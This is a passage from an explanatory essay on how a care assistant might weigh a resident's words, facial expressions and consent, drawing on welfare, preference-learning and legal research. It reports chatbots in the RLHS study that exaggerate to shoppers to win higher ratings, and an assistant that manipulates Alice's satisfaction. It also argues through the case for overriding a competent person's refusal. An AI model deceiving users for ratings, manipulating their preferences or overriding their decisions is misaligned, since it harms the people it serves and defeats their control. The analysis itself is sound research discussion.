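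Researchers have therefore compared what models say they prefer with what they do, such as which conversation topics they pick and where they go in a virtual environment with costs and rewards. The two often agreed, though more in some models than in others. But the models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire were inconsistent when it was reworded without changing its meaning, and the researchers were uncertain whether they had measured welfare at all. The agreement is evidence that some models have fairly stable preferences, but weaker evidence of feeling, because the statements and the choices come from the same training. *AI Wellbeing* argues that preferences might be enough for welfare. On several leading theories, a system that stores goals, makes plans and acts on them has desires, and it could then be better or worse off even if it were not conscious. Many philosophers would deny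 that anything without consciousness can be better or worse off.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that artificial systems should be designed to evoke emotions in users that fit the systems' actual capacities and moral status, meaning whether and how much they matter for their own sake. A program that feels nothing shouldn't plead for its life, and a system that could suffer shouldn't be presented as a bland text box. They also imagine a company whose sentient assistants want rest but are built to express delight at working 168 hours a week. The policy can be hard to apply because experts disagree about which systems can feel. Giving a sentient system a furry face could also reinforce people's habit of caring only about things that resemble mammals.

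### Adding up different people's feelings

Even when everyone clearly has feelings, the assistant may have to choose whose feelings to favour. Suppose the resident and her livelier neighbour spend Thursday afternoons together, and the assistant can arrange either a walk or some music. The resident would much rather walk, and the neighbour mildly prefers music. The resident's face brightens by one unit for each unit of pleasure she feels, while the neighbour's brightens by three.

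| | Resident's pleasure | Neighbour's pleasure | Total pleasure | Resident's brightness | Neighbour's brightness | Total brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Music | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 21 | 23 |

The walk gives the two women more pleasure, but the music produces more brightness, so an assistant that adds up raw readings will choose the music. It will side with the neighbour every week unless the resident's preference is more than three times as strong as the neighbour's.

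The obvious correction is to rescale each person's readings by her own range:

rescaled reading = (reading − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

If the resident's readings have run from 0 to 10 over the past year and the neighbour's from 0 to 30, the walk now scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 and the music 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so the assistant chooses the walk.

It got this right because rescaling assumes that everyone's best recorded moments feel equally good and their worst equally bad, which can't be checked from the readings. Each reading is expressiveness multiplied by feeling, and the camera records only the result. If the neighbour's face were no more expressive than the resident's, and she felt everything three times as intensely, the recordings would be identical. But the music would then be the better choice, and rescaling would have removed a real difference.

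That assumption is least plausible when people have had very different lives. Suppose a man's feelings over the past year stayed between 4 and 6 on some true scale, while a woman's ranged from −10 to 10. A cold cup of tea that takes him from 6 to 4 spans his entire range, so it counts as a loss of 1. An injury that takes her from 5 to −10 spans three quarters of hers, so it counts as a loss of only 0.75. The assistant would therefore attend to his tea before her injury.

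The choice of scale can determine the outcome of a comparison between species. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest that an elephant might have more intense pleasures and pains than a snail. Suppose the assistant instead gives every creature the same range of one unit. If someone sweeps the kitchen and 1,000 ants each lose a tenth of a unit, the total loss is 100 units, while the resident can gain at most 1. If the assistant uses raw expression of feeling as its scale, the ants hardly count. Some philosophers look for a common unit in the effects feelings have on a mind, such as how strongly a pain captures attention. But that measure may be meaningful only relative to how much attention a creature has.

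Stated and revealed preferences are also hard to compare between people. The Boltzmann model predicts exactly the same choices if we double every utility and halve β, the measure of how reliably a person chooses. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether someone cares a lot but chooses carelessly or cares little but chooses carefully. Similarly, two people who rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10 on a questionnaire may mean different things by 7, and putting their answers on a common scale doesn't remove that difference.

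Counting votes avoids having to measure how strong each preference is, but it lets a majority with a slight preference override a minority that would suffer badly. It can also fail to produce a consistent winner. If one animal ranks three drinks A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pfefferle and colleagues report how often these cycles occur and how far individuals disagree with the group's ranking, so readers can see when an average doesn't represent any individual.

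A designer who can't find the right scale can still check how much a decision depends on it. In the table, the walk is better if a unit of the neighbour's brightness counts for less than two-thirds of a unit of the resident's. The assistant would need to know a lot about both women to be confident of that. If the choice were between relieving the sister's severe pain and sparing the neighbour a slightly dull afternoon, almost any plausible scale would give the same answer.

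## Using reports and feelings together

Unlike her sister or the rat, the resident can speak for herself, so the assistant has two kinds of evidence about whether visits are good for her. She has said she wants no visitors, but she looks brighter when they come. The assistant can treat both as noisy signs of how good the visits are for her, which it can't observe directly, and work out how much each should count.

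### Several signs of one quantity

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a general method for learning from very different kinds of human behaviour. They treat each behaviour as a choice by someone who usually picks what serves her goals. To interpret the choice, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's own actions. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. A robot can even learn from a row of aligned shoes, because somebody took the trouble to align them.

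The method uses the Boltzmann model of noisy choice. Suppose visits either benefit the resident by g or harm her by g, and refusing them has a value of 0 for her. She refuses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βg)) if visits harm her and 1/(1 + exp(βg)) if they help. If βg is 1.1, these probabilities are about 75% and 25%, so she is three times as likely to refuse if visits harm her as if they help.

That figure depends on the options she had. If a set-up screen offered only "visitors at any time" and "no visitors", she may have picked the second to keep strangers out, even though she would have preferred "friends on Thursdays". Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot can draw the wrong conclusion when it has to guess which options the person had.

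Her brightness isn't a choice, and facial reactions aren't among the kinds of behaviour they cover. The assistant needs a separate estimate of how often she brightens at visits that are good for her and at visits that aren't. If the figures are 80% and 20%, a brighter mood counts 4 to 1 in favour. With W standing for whether visits are good for her, Bayes' rule combines the two signs:

P(W | report, affect) ∝ P(report | W) × P(affect | W) × P(W).

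If the odds that visits help her started even, they are now 1 × 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, or a probability of about 57%.

Suppose she also has good manners, and brightens out of politeness at half the visits where she otherwise wouldn't. She then looks brighter at 90% of the good visits and 60% of the others, so looking brighter favors a good visit by only 1.5 to 1. The odds fall to 1 × 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2, and the probability to about 33%. Her face and words are the same in both calculations, but the assistant reaches opposite conclusions because of an assumption about her manners, which it can't check by looking at her face.

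### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the signs are independent once W is fixed, a condition that Jeon and colleagues state. If they aren't independent, multiplying them quickly produces far too much confidence. For example, ten visits on which she seemed cheerful, at 4 to 1 each, would give odds of about a million to one, even if the cake was what pleased her each time.

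The resident's words and facial expressions can also mislead together. Suppose that on a fifth of visits, whether good or bad for her, she puts on a show for her guest by smiling and saying that she had a lovely time. On the other visits she is frank. If the visit is bad for her, she neither smiles nor praises it. If it is good, she smiles 75% of the time and, independently, praises it 50% of the time.

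A smile alone favours the visit by 4 to 1 (80% against 20%), and praise alone by 3 to 1 (60% against 20%). She both smiles and praises the visit on 50% of good visits and 20% of bad ones, so the two signs together give odds of 2.5 to 1, or 71%. Multiplying the separate odds would wrongly give 12 to 1, or 92%. The two signs together are weaker evidence than either one alone because she always gives both when she is pretending, but often only one when she is honestly pleased.

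The assistant could include such polite displays in its model, or look for evidence that manners are less likely to affect, such as whether she later asks when her friend is coming back. Both are hard to get right, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of a person may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### When to ask her

A learner can also choose what evidence to collect. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should request whichever kind of feedback is likely to reduce its uncertainty most, after accounting for burdens such as the time required from the person. In their simulations, demonstrations were most useful early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons became more useful later.

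Suppose the assistant puts the chance that a visit would be good for the resident at 57%, and can either take another camera reading or ask her whether she would like to see her friend after all. The reading is bright on 60% of good visits and 40% of bad ones, while her answer is right 80% of the time. The reading gives about 0.03 bits of information and the answer about 0.27, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Each new reading tends to add a little less than the one before, so it would take about a dozen to match one answer, and more if the readings repeat each other's errors.

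Another reading is still better when the resident is asleep or has already answered the same question three times this week. Asking can also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people form many preferences while answering, so their answers depend on the wording and on whether they choose, rate or price the options. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. The resident may say yes to "Wouldn't it be nice to see him?" when she would not say yes to a neutral question.

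Information also has practical value only if it could change what the assistant does. If the assistant will respect her refusal whatever the camera records, more readings of her face won't change what it does on Thursday, but a new answer from her could.

### The authority of a refusal

The calculation treats "no visitors" as evidence about her welfare, like a frown. If it were only evidence, enough smiles could outweigh it, and at 57% the assistant would invite the friend in. But it is her home, so her refusal also withholds permission. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would help still can't perform it on a competent patient who refuses.

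The case for overriding her is that always obeying her can also harm her. If the 57% figure is right, obedience leaves her worse off more often than not. People refuse things they would have enjoyed because they predict their feelings badly, and a good friend sometimes turns up anyway.

One reply is that she probably knows best. The figure of 57% assumes that she judges visits correctly 75% of the time and the assistant 80%, with independent errors. If she is right 90% of the time, then when they disagree she is right with probability

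(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

An assistant that is right 80% of the time overall would therefore be wrong in most of the cases where it disagreed with her. This is a good reason for today's systems to defer, but it gets weaker as they improve. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, it would be right in 68% of their disagreements. If a system understood her better than she understood herself, the only reason left to respect her refusal would be the claim that the decision belongs to her.

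That claim has limits too, because people sometimes give conflicting instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, she can't use it to resist temptation, but if it always follows the first, she can't change her mind. Assistants should probably follow the latest instruction in most cases, since people seldom mean to bind themselves, but Alice explicitly said that she did.

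### Competence

Whether a refusal binds others usually depends on whether the person is competent to make the decision. In Northern Ireland, she is incompetent only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand, retain, appreciate or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. An odd or unwise choice isn't enough, so the resident's dislike of visitors doesn't make her incompetent. Her sister, who has advanced dementia and no longer speaks, would probably fail the test.

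The sister's feelings might still have some authority. The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) concerned adults who lack the legal capacity to decide where they live and whose care amounts to confinement. According to the usual reading of the 2014 ruling *Cheshire West*, such people could not validly consent to that care, however content they seemed. Those who were under continuous supervision and not free to leave therefore had legal safeguards, including the right to a court review of their care arrangement.

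In June 2026, seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled the earlier decision. They held that a person may lack legal capacity but still be aware enough of her living arrangements to know, and to communicate, whether she is happy with them. She can then give or withhold valid consent by expressing her wishes and feelings. The revised code of practice that led to the case requires more than acquiescence, and the court said that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

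The ruling gives some weight to the views of people who might otherwise have been ignored. But when a person validly consents, she no longer counts in law as deprived of her liberty, so she loses the safeguards that came with that status. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. A person who has lived under supervision for years may look content because she no longer expects anything else.

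An assistant can do more harm by wrongly inferring consent than by wrongly inferring refusal. If the sister pushes a visitor's hand away and the assistant mistakes this for a refusal, she misses a visit, but if it mistakes her stillness for permission, she may have to endure something she cannot stop. The assistant should therefore require stronger evidence that she consents than that she objects.

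### Reversibility and later endorsement

Overriding someone is easier to justify when the result can be undone. An unwanted visit lasts half an hour, whereas selling the resident's house because she seems lonely in it would be very hard to reverse. But overriding her about even a short visit can have lasting effects. She may stop telling the assistant what she wants, or start guarding her expression, which would leave it with worse evidence for every later decision.

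Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. If the resident falls, hits her head and says she doesn't want an ambulance, the assistant can't wait a week to learn whether she meant it. Both tests lead to the same conclusion here, because the blow may have impaired her judgement and the harm from waiting may be permanent. Neither reason applies to Thursday's visit, which the friend can easily postpone.

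People who override someone often expect her to thank them later. She will know by then how things turned out, but her endorsement is a flawed test because the assistant can influence it. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified. Carroll and colleagues say that judging a system by people's final preferences gives it "carte blanche" to influence them.

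Endorsement can shift even if nobody tries to change it. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Those people chose for themselves, so the effect may be smaller when an assistant chooses. But if the resident only slightly prefers solitude, her approval a month after the visits begin may come partly from having got used to them.

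A stricter test would ask her earlier self as well. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as having the system do nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

Suppose the resident would rate an uninvited visit at −2 in January but at +5 in March, after several visits. She would rate inaction at 0 both times. The visit fails the test because her January rating is below 0, even though her March rating is higher. Asking her again in March could pass, as long as she didn't mind in January the idea of being asked again. The test may therefore permit asking her again even when it rules out overriding her stated preference.

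### Vetoes and alarms

A designer can build the authority of a refusal into the assistant as a veto. The resident's instructions determine which actions are allowed, and the assistant uses both her words and her feelings to choose among those:

choose the allowed action a with the highest E[W | report, affect, a].

Once she has ruled out visits, the assistant can't treat them as an option again, however happy she looks. Her expression can still help it choose between things she hasn't ruled out, such as music and a walk, or decide when to ring her daughter if she hasn't ruled that out. The weakness of a veto is that it can outlast the reason for it. If she refused visitors because she had a chapter to finish, the assistant would keep turning friends away after she had finished it.

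Her feelings can help with this if the assistant treats them only as a reason to ask her a question. When the friend calls, the assistant tells him she isn't seeing anyone at present. Later, it tells her that he called, mentions that she seemed to enjoy his last visit, and asks whether she wants to keep the rule.

An inaccurate sensor can still be useful as an alarm. Suppose she now allows visits, 10% of them are bad for her, and the camera detects distress at 60% of the bad visits and falsely detects it at 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 visits, it raises 15 alarms, and only six are correct. An assistant that ended a visit at every alarm would cut short nine good visits. If it instead quietly asked her about the visit afterwards, it would ask unnecessarily nine times but learn about six bad visits. It would still miss the other four bad visits and any unhappiness that she never shows.

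Keerthana and Gupta propose a health-app framework that sets a limit on emotional harm and also gives the system an estimate of the user's emotion, along with her history and characteristics. But when she shows signs of distress, the system avoids an action instead of asking her about the distress.

### Asking after the outcome

Another design delays the question until the person has seen what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice immediately is rating how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating. In the paper's method, a language model first simulates what the shopper buys and whether it suits her, and then an evaluator judges the advice. The chatbot's praise doesn't improve the simulated product, so the chatbot gains little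 by lying.

Language models played the shoppers and evaluators during training, but the researchers tested the results on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking a chatbot. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

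| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot were just as satisfied at the time, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. For the second chatbot, the two were significantly correlated, so honest advice also made people's first reactions more informative.

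This is good evidence that waiting for the outcome removes a reward for giving false hope. It is weaker evidence about welfare, because nobody can look up whether a month of visits was good for the resident the way they can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. The experimenters also assigned each person's requirement, so the chatbots could not change what people wanted. A hindsight rating from someone whose wants have changed would raise the same problem as Alice's satisfaction.

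The length of the delay also matters. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive soon after they started using AI but gradually lost expertise. A survey after the first month could have recorded the higher productivity and missed the loss of expertise.

### Separating impulse from considered preference

A person's choices can also conflict with what she would want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may want the host to refill it, or may hope the host will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be a safer guess.

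Their model gives a user of an online platform two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one hooks it. The considered self decides whether to open the app and, when nothing has hooked the impulsive self, whether to stay. Let v be the value of an item to the considered self while she is still interested, W the value of doing something else instead, q the chance that her interest survives each item, and p the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. If she opens the app at all, the expected number of items and her expected net benefit are

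items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose the resident reads short articles on her tablet, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

As the articles become harder to put down, she reads twice as many and gets less and less out of them. If p rises any further, she is better off never opening the app, and her reading suddenly drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises use leaves the user with no net benefit. If it improves the quality of the articles instead, use and benefit rise together. A platform that measures only how long people stay can't tell whether its articles are getting better or just harder to put down.

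The model assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones, so it doesn't establish which self is right. That assumption seems fair for crisps, but the resident's case is harder because her refusal looks like the considered preference and her brightness like the impulse. The assumption therefore favours the refusal before the assistant has learned anything about visits, even though people can reflect carefully and still be wrong about what they will enjoy.

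Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the distinction with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained a separate model to predict each answer, then gave new participants a recommendation from one of the two models. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the models would have recommended different articles. The "actual" model was more likely to suggest an article about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" model one with personal finance tips.

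When the recommended article matched people's predicted actual preference, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% when it matched their predicted ideal preference. Everyone then had to read the article so the researchers could compare reactions. On a seven-point scale, readers enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.02 against 3.52), but felt better off after the "ideal" ones (3.91 against 3.20) and thought their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also willing to pay more for the "ideal" service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

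A system trained on clicks or enjoyment would have learned to recommend the scandal article, while one trained on whether people judged themselves better off would have learned to recommend the finance tips. But people made those judgements right after reading a single article. Khambatta and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's finances improved, and some readers may have said the tips left them better off because they thought such articles should.
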